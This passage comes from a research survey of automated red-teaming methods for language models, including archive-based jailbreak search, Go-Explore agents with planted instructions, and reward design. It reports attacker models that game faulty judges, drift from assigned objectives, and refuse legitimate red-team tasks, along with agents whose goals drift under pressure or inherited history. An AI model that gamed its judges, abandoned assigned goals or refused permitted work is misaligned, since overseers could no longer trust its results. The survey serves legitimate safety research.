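A grid with one prompt per cell cannot return more prompts than it has cells. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed this limit. In each iteration, its system generates many candidates, scores each one separately, and adds every candidate that scores above 0.6 to the cell without replacing the prompts already there.

After 1,000 iterations against four small models, the archives held about 6,400 to 10,400 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. But the two methods had nearly the same diversity score, about 0.84 on most models, based on how many single words the prompts shared. To save computation, the researchers calculated that score using only the best prompt from each cell, so it doesn't measure whether the hundred or so prompts in a typical cell differ from one another.

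The reported success rates are also hard to interpret. Against one model, the best prompt per cell succeeded 96% of the time with RainbowPlus and 54% with Rainbow Teaming. Against another, Rainbow Teaming succeeded between 3% and 14% of the time, depending on the prompts it started from. In the original Rainbow Teaming experiments, the success rate exceeded 90% on every target, but the mutator had 70 billion parameters, while the one in *RainbowPlus* had three billion. Some of the improvement may come from RainbowPlus working better with a weak mutator.

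Storing every prompt that passes a threshold also weakens the protection that comes from limiting each cell to one prompt. If the search draws parents evenly from all stored prompts, a cell with 500 prompts supplies 500 times as many parents as a cell with one. Drawing a cell first and then a prompt within it would avoid this.

### Strategies in place of text

An attacker can reword one strategy many times and appear to have found many strategies. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, tried to prevent this by evolving descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description is a short record with fields for the attack's main strategy, an optional second strategy and its format. A program uses the record to fill in a template, which produces the prompt. Each mutation changes a field, and therefore some part of the attack's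 approach.

The grid had six strategies, six formats and six ranges of length, or 216 cells. With a population of 30 over 30 generations, the search filled 36 cells, and the number of filled cells levelled off around generation 20. The search found at least ten combinations of strategy and format per target. The targets, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were vulnerable to different combinations, so a search on one model would have given a misleading picture of another.

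Mitra takes the plateau as a sign that the budget was large enough to explore this space, but the 180 empty cells leave other explanations open. Mouret and Clune note that a cell can stay empty because no solution fits it or because the search failed to find one. A template produced every prompt from the same generic request, so many combinations probably could not produce prompts of all six lengths.

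The judge was also crude. It looked for phrases typical of refusals and gave 1 for compliance, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for a refusal. It misjudged about 12% of a sample of 50 responses. No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4, so the search could not distinguish promising attacks from useless ones. New attacks could fill empty cells but could not improve on the attacks already in filled cells.

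Evolving strategies solves the problem of rewording, but the search can only combine the six strategies on its list, not discover new ones.

### Groups without a grid

Another approach derives the categories from the attacks themselves. In biology, members of a species compete and breed mainly with one another. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) applies this idea to prompts. Its system groups prompts by how compatible their texts are, then uses the groups to decide which prompts to combine or alter. It stops breeding from a group whose best score has not improved for seven generations.

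An archive without a grid still needs a definition of similarity. The study compared two definitions, the first based on the distance between text embeddings. The second used a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and treated two prompts as similar if each seemed to imply the other.

There were also two ways to form groups. In the first, the highest-scoring prompt in a group is its leader, and others join if they are close enough to it. The second joins prompts in chains. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in the same group even when A and C have little in common.

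The researchers first sorted 3,139 existing prompts with each combination. They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 new prompts per run, and added a version with no groups. Llama 3.1 8B was both attacker and target, and an OpenAI moderation model scored the answers. The last two columns give medians over the ten runs.

| Similarity and grouping | Groups among existing prompts | Share in the largest group | Groups at the end of a run | Average score of the top 50 prompts |
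|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leaders | 356 | 6% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chains | 167 | 14% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leaders | 463 | 2% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, chains | 10 | 96% | 2 | 0.80 |
| No groups | | | | 0.60 |

The results depended heavily on how similarity was defined. With chains based on implication, 96% of the grouped prompts were in a single group, and about 81% were in a group about some other topic. With chains based on embeddings, only 1.7% were in a group about another topic.

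Yet the search with two groups scored as well as the one with 55. The confidence intervals for the differences between grouping by chains and grouping by leaders include zero, so it's unclear from this study which finds stronger attacks. But the chains based on implication produced less varied attacks. Among their highest-scoring prompts, 70 that belonged to no group covered only seven topics, and 34 of those 70 descended from the same starting prompt. With embeddings, 21 high-scoring groups covered 20 topics.

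In every version, the 50 best prompts grew more alike over the run. Keeping more species did not reliably slow this. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of species alone does not establish quality-diversity, and they recommend reporting diversity, topic coverage and scores separately.

The decline resembles what Tava found in trained attackers, whose successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacks in the full pool were. If one kind of prompt scores best, a list of the 50 highest-scoring prompts will contain many similar ones, even when the population also includes lower-scoring prompts of other kinds. Speciation keeps those other kinds available as parents but does not put them on the list.

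### Seeds and reward shaping in the Go-Explore case study

An archive can also hold states that an agent has reached. Go-Explore, an algorithm first used on games, picks a seldom-visited state from its archive, restores it, tries several actions from there and stores any new states it reaches.

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted Go-Explore to test a GPT-4o-mini agent that could use files, email and the web. They planted malicious instructions in some of the files. They counted a "finding" whenever a detector raised an alarm. To count a "verified attack", they also required evidence that text from an untrusted source had led directly to a dangerous action and that the action had succeeded. Between 70% and 90% of findings were false alarms.

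The study reports 28 runs in its main record:

| What the researchers varied | Runs | Findings per run | Verified attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time, prompts and an input filter | 6 | 0 to 4 | none |
| How the archive tells states apart, with five random seeds | 10 | 0 to 16 | not reported |
| A longer run to verify attacks, with the filter on | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Reward bonuses on or off | 2 | 1 and 16 | none |
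| Three additions, separately and together | 5 | 0 to 18 | 1 |
| Single agents and groups of agents | 4 | 0 to 26 | 10 |

To tell whether a state is new, the archive reduces it to a signature. One version recorded only the names of the tools the agent had used. An agent that refuses a request uses no tools, so very different requests produce the same empty signature. According to Bhatt and colleagues, this put 96% of attack intentions into a single cell. A fuller version also recorded recent messages and the tools' inputs and outputs. The researchers ran both versions with the same five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

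| Seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, full signature |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The paper's headline is an eightfold spread of outcomes between seeds, but the factor of eight compares the two signatures on seed 42, where the full signature had 16 findings and the other had two. Across seeds, the full signature ranged from none to 16. The underlying warning is sound, and the table supports it more strongly than the headline does. Without seed 42, both signatures average exactly 1.75 findings, so the apparent advantage of the full signature comes from a single run.

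Bhatt and colleagues tested reward shaping, which adds bonus points to steer a search towards promising behaviour. The bonuses rewarded new states, suspicious patterns and, most heavily, verified attacks. With the full signature, they cut findings from 16 to one and tool use from 84 calls to seven, so exploration collapsed. With the simple signature, they raised findings from two to 18 and tool use from four calls to 136, but every finding was a false positive.

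The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that reward shaping consistently does harm. Each comparison has only one run with the bonuses and one without, all on seed 42, and the bonuses increased activity in one comparison and decreased it in the other. None of the four runs produced a verified attack, so the bonuses did not reduce the number of real successes. The false positives do fit a familiar pattern, in which a search rewarded for setting off a faulty detector sets it off more often.

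### Whether repeated runs add variety

If the seed makes so much difference, a red team might run many searches and pool the results. Bhatt and colleagues tested this separately from the 28 runs, using up to 100 agents, each with its own seed. Additional seeds mostly produced more examples of known weaknesses. With the input filter off, 20 agents found four types of attack, and 100 agents found 54 attacks but still only four types. With the filter on, all the attacks were of one type.

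In the main record, groups of three simple agents also found two or three attacks spanning two types, while one agent with all the researchers' improvements found five attacks of a single type. These are single results on the unusual seed, so they illustrate how counting attacks differs from counting types but are weak evidence about which method is better.

*Digital Red Queen* (Sakana AI, 2026) studies convergence between runs in Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to disable one another. A language model writes the programs. In each round, it evolves a new one to beat those from earlier rounds, and MAP-Elites keeps the candidates within the round varied. Over many rounds, programs from independent runs became more alike in behavior but not in code.

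This convergence isn't necessarily a failure, since there may be few strategies that can beat many different opponents. For a red team, though, it means that separate runs can't be treated as independent samples of all the attacks that could work. Comparing the text of the attacks could also fail to reveal that the runs had found the same method.

### What a full grid covers

The main criticism of grid-based search is that a full grid shows coverage only of the categories its designers chose. In the library example, the chatbot might give wrong hours for one branch. The grid has no descriptor for branches, so a question about that branch would compete with every other question of the same length and period, and the search could find the weakness and then discard it. Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed categories as a limitation, and so does *RainbowPlus*.

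Adding categories helps only up to a point. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With ten categories per descriptor, two descriptors make 100 cells, three make 1,000 and six make a million. Their method divides the space into regions without this growth, but someone still has to choose the descriptors.

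Defenders of the grid can answer that users are meant to choose its categories, since Mouret and Clune designed MAP-Elites to show how performance varies along dimensions that interest the user. A developer whose policy forbids ten kinds of harm has good reason to test all ten, and an empty or weak cell shows where testing has been limited. This argument is strong for categories of harm, because the developer decides what counts as harm, but much weaker for styles of attack, because an outsider can choose a style the developer has never thought of.

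The categories may also help a search find attacks that it would otherwise miss, even if the list is incomplete. Rainbow Teaming's advantage over its two restricted versions supports this, as does an experiment in which Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse prompts from 12 archives. PAIR, which does not use the grid, succeeded on 14% of its attempts before the training and on none afterwards, so the protection extended to at least one other method, though not a very strong one.

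In the same experiment, a filled cell showed that one attack of that kind existed, but training the model to resist it left others that worked in many of the same cells. After training, only 0.3% of prompts from three held-out archives still worked. But when the researchers ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, with the same 100 cells, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

*PIPETTE* answers the criticism more directly by letting the categories in its dictionary emerge from successful attacks. Designers then choose a measure of similarity instead of a list of categories, and the speciation experiments show how much can depend on that measure. Labeling the finished archive with categories that the search never used is a practical check, which *CoFiBreak* applied to a trained attacker. If an archive looks varied only under its own labels, the search has probably filled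 the grid by rewording attacks.

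## Reports of attackers that abandon the assigned objective

A novelty reward or an archive can keep attacks varied, but neither ensures that they still pursue the assigned objective. The attackers that Beutel and colleagues trained drew many unsafe replies but usually missed their assigned goals. Other red-teaming developers describe attackers that drift off topic, answer the harmful request themselves, refuse the task or learn to satisfy a faulty judge. Some measured these failures, while others mention them only to explain why they added a check.

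### Attacks that succeed at something else

An attacker has many chances to stray from its objective in a conversation of several messages. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this intent drift in *SEMA*. Their example starts with a request for help breaking into someone's computer and ends with a discussion of the ethics of unauthorized access. An attacker that reads each reply before writing its next message tends to pick up the reply's subject, so a few harmless deflections early in the conversation can make the rest of it harmless too. Their attacker, SEMA, avoids this by writing all its messages before the conversation begins, but it cannot adapt to the replies.

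When an attacker drifts to a harmless question, the target has no reason to refuse, so a judge that checks only for refusals counts the conversation as a success. The table shows how three attack methods scored against OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B under three judges. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection.

| | No refusal phrase in the reply | HarmBench classifier | Language model as judge |
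|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 88.3% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Crescendo | 58.5% | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| SEMA | 62.7% | 57.7% | 36.0% |

ActorAttack ranks first under the most lenient judge and last under the other two. Feng and colleagues interpret its drop as a sign of strong intent drift, though some replies may have stayed on the subject but been too vague or harmless to count. The two stricter judges' results also differ, by 22 percentage points for SEMA.

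An attacker can also stay near the subject but miss the objective. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some failed conversations the attacker's questions were still innocuous near the end. This failure, which the paper calls harmfulness drift, was more common against GPT-oss-20B than against a smaller Qwen model.

The usual check is to make relevance a condition of the reward. SEMA's reward is

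½ × alignment × (risk + detail),

where each term runs from 0 to 1 and alignment measures how well the final reply matches the original request. A harmful, detailed reply on the wrong subject has an alignment of 0 and earns nothing.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a similar formula for the target's reply and adds a separate score for the attacker's own messages. A language model rates them from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the objective (f), compliance with the assigned strategy (c) and coherence (h). The score is

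f × (c + h) / 200.

A fluent message that follows the strategy perfectly scores 0.9 if its faithfulness is 9 and 0.1 if its faithfulness is 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues added this score to stop the attacker from drifting to "easier but off-target attacks". Their ablation study, which removed parts of the method one at a time, did not test this score, so its separate effect is unknown.

Feng and colleagues tested their alignment term by removing it. Average success against three targets fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, while the share of replies without a refusal rose. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that explores several branches of a conversation during training, while a classifier cuts off any branch that has left the subject. Training without this pruning lowered success from 71.5% to 61.5%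 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 70.5% to 63.5% on Gemma 2 9B and from 86.5% to 83.0% on Mistral 7B. The tests used no pruning, so the attacker had apparently learned to stay on the subject without it.

### Attackers that answer the request themselves

An attacker is given a harmful request and instructed to get the target to fulfil it. In role confusion, the attacker fulfils the request itself, so the target goes untested. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this "a common failure mode in multi-turn training" but give no rate. A likely cause is that most of a chat model's earlier training consisted of answering requests.

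The reward can make the confusion worse. If the attacker's message already contains the answer, the target may only have to repeat or tidy it, and a judge that reads only the reply will rate the reply as relevant and detailed. OpenAI's rule against attacks that already contain the forbidden content prevents this.

Bullwinkel and colleagues check the attacker's message for formatting typical of an answer, such as headings, code blocks and numbered lists, and set the message's score to zero if they find any. The check takes little compute, but it is indirect, so it would miss an answer written in plain paragraphs and reject a genuine attack that included a numbered list.

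The zero also applies to only one part of the reward. The method standardizes the reply and message scores within each group of attempts, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. Suppose a confused attempt is one standard deviation above average on the reply and one below on the message. Its total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training still reinforces it. OpenAI gives an invalid attack no reward, which prevents this whenever the validity check works.

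Role confusion also occurs without any attack training. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents negotiated as customer and seller over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. Sometimes one agent began to speak for the other side, as when a customer agent started offering packages as if it were the hotel. Depending on the model, this happened in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, and it affected customer agents more than seller agents. It began at turn 7.6 on average.

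About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction, so measuring task completion would not have revealed the problem. Instructing the agent to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate it, and it was only slightly less common in models that reasoned before replying (33%) than in those that did not (38%). The rate fell to about 9% when the agent had to begin each reply by declaring its role. That test excluded Google's Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, so comparing its result with the overall figures overstates the improvement.

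Conversation length cannot fully explain why attackers abandon their objectives. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs on conversations of at most three turns, while the negotiating agents typically lost their roles after seven or eight.

Training can also make an attacker less able to produce a usable attack. Guo and colleagues first taught their attacker a fixed output format. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs that broke the format rose from almost zero to more than 70%. They suspect that the penalty for a failed attempt also fell on the parts the attacker had formatted correctly. Exempting those parts from the penalty kept the share of malformed conversations below 50% for most of training. OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training, partly to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

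### Attackers that decline or hedge

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack usually looks harmful, so an attacker model may refuse it. *CoP* (2025) calls this direct refusal and warns that it can undermine an entire red-teaming system. Feng and colleagues tried to train a small Llama model as an attacker without first preparing it for the task. It refused every time and learned nothing, because GRPO gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails.

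Hedging is harder to spot. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that models trained to reason before answering often identified the task as adversarial in their private reasoning, then added disclaimers or refused. To counter this, they also scored the reasoning, multiplying a rating for commitment to the attacker's role by the sum of the ratings for conciseness and faithfulness. The score of their reasoning attacker, Qwen3.5-9B, started near zero and began to rise after about ten training steps. Its success rate on AdvBench rose from 0% before training to 79.1% after.

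Removing a model's refusals does not make it a good attacker. In the same study, a version of Qwen2.5-14B without refusals succeeded on 22.5% of AdvBench requests with a single message, about the same as the ordinary version (23.3%). Attack training raised the ordinary version to 79.1%.

Refusals also distort what a red team learns about the target, because attackers refuse most often on the most sensitive subjects. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security firm Dreadnode reports that the model directing the firm's tests sometimes refuses legitimate work. Highly aligned models decline to plan tests on subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. The firm therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as the attacker in a study of a Meta model.

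Suppose an attacker declines 40 of 100 assigned tasks and succeeds at half of the other 60. The reported success rate is 30%, although the target failed half of the tests it faced. Counting the attacker's refusals separately can keep a developer from mistaking them for resistance by the target.

An attacker that refuses its first task has not drifted, because it never pursued the objective. It is following its earlier training, as its developer may well want. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model intended for the work, as OpenAI did in some experiments with an internal "helpful-only" model.

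### Scores that rise without a real success

Feng and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case of judge exploitation. They rewarded an attacker whenever the target's reply contained no refusal. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The target never refused, and the stricter judge found no successful attacks.

Stronger attackers have more ways to abandon the assigned objective. OpenAI notes that an agent can "cheat" by editing parts of the target's session that a real attacker could not reach. GPT-Red's validity checks, which use ordinary programs and language models, guard against this. For harmful requests, a filter also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have. OpenAI says it confirmed by inspection that the checks work well, but publishes no error rate.

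Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEMA-Auto* that a score can rise without any training. Many attack methods consult a judge after every reply and stop as soon as it reports a success. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed replies, independently each time, a conversation of ten failed replies has a 40% chance of ending in a false success. Using the same judge for the final evaluation may repeat the mistake. Letting the attacker decide when to stop removes that judge, but in their experiments the attacker was making the same decision every time within one or two training updates, until they trained the decision separately.

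The standard precaution is to evaluate attacks with a judge that was not used in training. Guo and colleagues trained with a small classifier and tested with GPT-4o, whose ratings agreed substantially with those of three human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge. Help Net Security warns that teams using such systems will have to separate real vulnerabilities from scoring errors among hundreds of automated findings.

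### Drift and misspecification

Feng and colleagues present the attacker that asked innocent questions as an extreme example of intent drift. Its questions did not serve the assigned objective, but they earned the highest possible reward. The fault was therefore misspecification, because the reward did not match what the researchers wanted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives a similar example outside red teaming, in which an agent improves a program's self-reported running time when the real objective is a faster program.

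Drift in the strict sense occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from the objective even though the reward still matches it. The conversations that He and colleagues describe as drifting towards harmlessness fit this definition, because they failed and earned no reward for success. So do the agents in *Echoing*, which were instructed to maximize their own side's score.

Reminding an attacker of its objective, or cutting off conversations that wander, can help when the reward is sound. But if the reward itself favours innocent questions, further training only makes the attacker better at asking them. The developer then has to change the reward or the judge and score the attacks again with an independent judge.

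Plotting the score the attacker is trained on and an independent rating of relevance over a run can help tell the cases apart. If relevance falls while the score stays high, the reward is probably the cause. If both fall together, drift is more likely. Some systems have both problems. Beutel and colleagues' reward gave up to half marks for an unsafe reply on the wrong subject, so it partly rewarded a change of goal.

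### How strict a relevance check should be

*MAD-MAX* (2025) uses a language model to answer yes or no to whether an attack asks for the same information as the assigned task, ignoring any story around the request. *RedTopic* (2025) instead treats covering a wide range of topics as part of the purpose of red teaming and measures how well the attacks do so. The two approaches suit different assignments, because a change of subject may extend coverage when the task is to find any unsafe behaviour but is a failure when the task is to elicit one particular behaviour.

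Even for a single behaviour, a strict check can exclude useful attacks. In the library example, a rule that every question must ask for opening hours would reject "Can I collect a book on Easter Monday?", though the answer could reveal that the chatbot has the hours wrong. A looser rule that questions must concern the library would let the tester drift to parking and fines.

He and colleagues derive their limit from successful conversations. For each point in a conversation, they measure how similar the attacker's messages were to the original request and set the limit, L, at the level that a quarter of those messages fell below. A message with similarity E below L gets a penalty of (L − E)/L. If L is 0.5, a similarity of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.6 gets none. As an absolute rule, this limit would have rejected a quarter of the messages that led to successes, so the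 researchers apply it only to failed conversations, where it shifts more of the blame onto the messages that strayed furthest.

The choice of which text to check also matters. SEMA's alignment term applies only to the final reply, so the attacker is free to choose its route. Feng and colleagues note that a moderate shift towards harmless subjects can sometimes help an attack, so a strict test of every message would remove some routes that work. Guo and colleagues did check every turn, and their success rates rose, but they did not measure variety in that comparison, so it is unclear how many different routes the pruning removed.

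## Simulations that test whether agents keep a fixed goal

In an attack loop, relevance can fall because of drift, but also because of the reward, the judge or the target's replies. Simulations remove most of these other causes because researchers give the agent a fixed goal, do not train it during the run, and use a program to check whether its actions serve the goal.

### A trading simulation with two rival goals

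Arike and colleagues put a language model in charge of a fictional investment fund. In the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), they instruct the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step is a trading quarter in which the agent receives new prices, looks up companies and buys or sells stocks. Each stock serves only one of the two goals, so the agent's trades show which goal it is pursuing, regardless of what it writes about its aims.

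Simulated messages push the agent towards the other goal, but none contains an instruction to change goals. If the agent's goal is to cut emissions, news articles report that rival funds earn more, and investors write to complain about poor returns. Once the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, it receives news articles praising the new strategy.

A variant of the simulation adds a temporary goal. The prompt tells the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, then to cut emissions. The agent has to notice for itself when the fund reaches that size. Arike, Donoway and colleagues reran the temporary phase whenever an agent ended it with less than 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks, according to *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the peer-reviewed version of the report. Every agent therefore had to reverse its earlier behaviour to return to its main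 goal.

The simulation has two drift scores. The score for action compares how the agent invests with and without pressure. Let φ be the share of its available money that it puts into stocks serving the assigned goal. Then

action drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure),

or zero if the result is negative. An agent that invests 80% of its money in the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

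The inaction drift score applies only after a temporary goal. It is the fraction of the final portfolio still in the stocks that served that goal, minus the fraction the same agent holds in those stocks at the end of an ordinary run. If the fractions are 45% and 5%, the score is 0.4. An agent that spends all its new money correctly but never sells its old stocks can score zero for action and high for inaction.

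Unspent money also raises the action score. Arike and colleagues count it because the agent gets repeated reminders to invest during the simulation, but a high score therefore does not always mean that the agent pursued the rival goal.

### Drift depends on the goal and the prompt

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per setting. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted over 30 steps of pressure. Action drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions.

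The two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, scoring above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The models may have preferred low emissions, or the messages in favour of low emissions may have been more persuasive. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A stronger prompt, which told the agent that it had only one goal and should ignore the other completely, nearly eliminated drift under pressure. Part of the drift with the plain prompt may therefore have come from how the agent interpreted its instructions, since a fund manager could reasonably take emissions into account when investors ask about them while still pursuing profit.

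Even with the stronger prompt, models had trouble returning to their original goal after a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps, even without pressure, and all the models drifted more after longer phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no action drift in any of its 240 runs with a temporary goal and only slight inaction drift after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

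Across models, inaction drift was higher than action drift. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, invested new money almost perfectly when there was no pressure, but the longer the temporary phase, the more it kept of the stocks it should have sold. A test of new decisions alone would have missed most of this failure.

### Distance from the instructions or imitation of the past

A long temporary phase puts many tokens between the instructions and the agent's later decisions, and it also fills the context with examples of the agent pursuing profit. To test the effect of distance alone, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all drift scores were much lower than after the real phase, so distance explains little of the drift.

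The researchers then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool use with random strings. If an agent copies what it appears to have done before, it should produce nonsense. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test generally did worst in this one. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive.

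The drift scores also overstate what the nonsense test shows. An agent that writes random strings cannot use its trading tools, so it buys nothing and receives the maximum drift score. The result suggests that imitation can override instructions, but it does not show an agent adopting a competing goal.

In another test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's history than after its own. Sonnet had never shown action drift in its own runs, but it showed some when continuing GPT-4o mini's. Most of the differences were again not statistically significant, but all were in the direction expected if the models imitate the history they are given.

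*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that a model imitates its own earlier replies by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. As an agent wrote a reply, it gave unusually high attention to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies. Attention to those replies grew as the conversation got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. Copying would produce this pattern, but attention weights alone do not prove that copying caused the agent's mistakes.

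### Newer models that inherit drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models and ten seeds per experiment. They scored drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money.

A fund with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero.

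Over 30 steps of pressure against a profit goal, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift. All the models had the same prompt, which was even more explicit than the strong prompt of Arike and colleagues, so clearer instructions partly explain the low drift. The newer models were also more resistant than GPT-4o mini.

The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let each newer model continue it for ten steps. The system prompt still set the profit goal, and the pressure continued. Several models that had resisted pressure in their own runs now drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal after taking over.

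The table compares this test with two others. In the goal-reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. In the conflict test, the system prompt set profit as the goal, but the user explicitly asked for low emissions in a message. "Reasoning" marks model versions that reason privately before acting.

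| | After taking over a drifted run | Follows the edited system prompt | Keeps the system goal in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | recovers | yes | always |
| GPT-5-mini | recovers | yes | always |
| Qwen3-235B | drifts further | no | more often than all but the GPT models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | drifts further | yes | rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | recovers partly | yes | rarely |
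| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | drifts somewhat | no | rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | recovers partly | usually | more often than without reasoning |

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user. Drift is not simply a failure to respect that hierarchy, because the conflict test predicts the takeover results only for the two GPT models. Qwen3-235B did comparatively well in the conflict test but badly after the takeover. The reasoning version of Gemini usually obeyed the user in the conflict test but resisted inherited drift better than Qwen did. A quick test of conflicting instructions therefore cannot replace a long simulation.

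Taking over after a temporary goal was harder. GPT-4o mini first spent 16 or 32 steps cutting emissions, then ten more in which it should have returned to profit, before the newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps in both cases, while the reasoning version of Gemini did so only with the 16-step phase. Most of the others correctly identified the goal and invested new money for profit, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited.

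Every model in the pressure takeover continued the same GPT-4o mini run. Results varied considerably across the ten seeds, but the experiment doesn't test whether another drifted history would have the same effect.

Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation and ran each experiment with five seeds. The agent orders a queue of emergency patients and must put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths push it to treat the sickest first. Drift is the number of pairs in which an uninsured patient is ahead of an insured one, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. In a queue of two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs can be wrong. If one uninsured patient is first and the other is last, two pairs are wrong and drift is 2/4, or 0.5.

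Inherited drift was much weaker in the hospital simulation. After a run with pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift, and after a temporary goal, only Qwen3-235B and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A new queue order also replaces the old one at once, whereas an inherited portfolio stays in place until the agent sells it.

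### Pressure that agrees with a model's values

The content of a goal affects how well models keep to it in these simulations. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing which of two values the instructions favoured. A coding agent handled 12 requests under a standing rule, such as favouring speed over an extra security check. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. Each model did ten runs per condition, and a program checked whether its code broke the rule.

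GPT-5 mini's violations rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request when the rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, but it showed no comparable drift when these were reversed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy when a rule required them to export users' data without anonymising it. Grok Code Fast 1 instead abandoned a privacy rule under pressure.

The program could not tell a deliberate violation from a coding mistake, so Saebo and colleagues had a language model look for signs of intent. This check confirmed GPT-5 mini's rise to 100%, but it did not confirm some of the violations that occurred without any pressure. For at least some models, then, an assigned goal is harder to keep when it conflicts with values learned in training, as a red-teaming agent's objective usually does.

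### Models released in 2026

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested how a history of harmful steps influences what a model chooses next, using 17 models, many of them released in 2026. Each of 100 short scenarios listed three harmful steps already taken, and the model had to choose between two safe and two harmful next steps. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose a harmful step, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the options appeared in other orders.

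However, when the prompt also asked for consistency with earlier behaviour, GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models chose a harmful step in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The same request after a harmless history produced harmful choices at most 8% of the time, so the history mattered as much as the request. Smaller models from the same developers were much less affected.

These results show that strong models can follow a bad history when an instruction points them towards it, but they do not measure drift directly. The scenarios gave the models no overall goal to abandon, and a model that obeyed the request for consistency was following its instructions. Each test was a single choice, with private reasoning switched off where possible. When a second experiment repeated the same condition, Claude Opus 4.7's rate was about 70% instead of 91%, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

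Some 2026 models also pick up working habits from a history they inherit, without being asked to. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping, travel and web-search tasks. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B usually mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model, and its later performance suffered.

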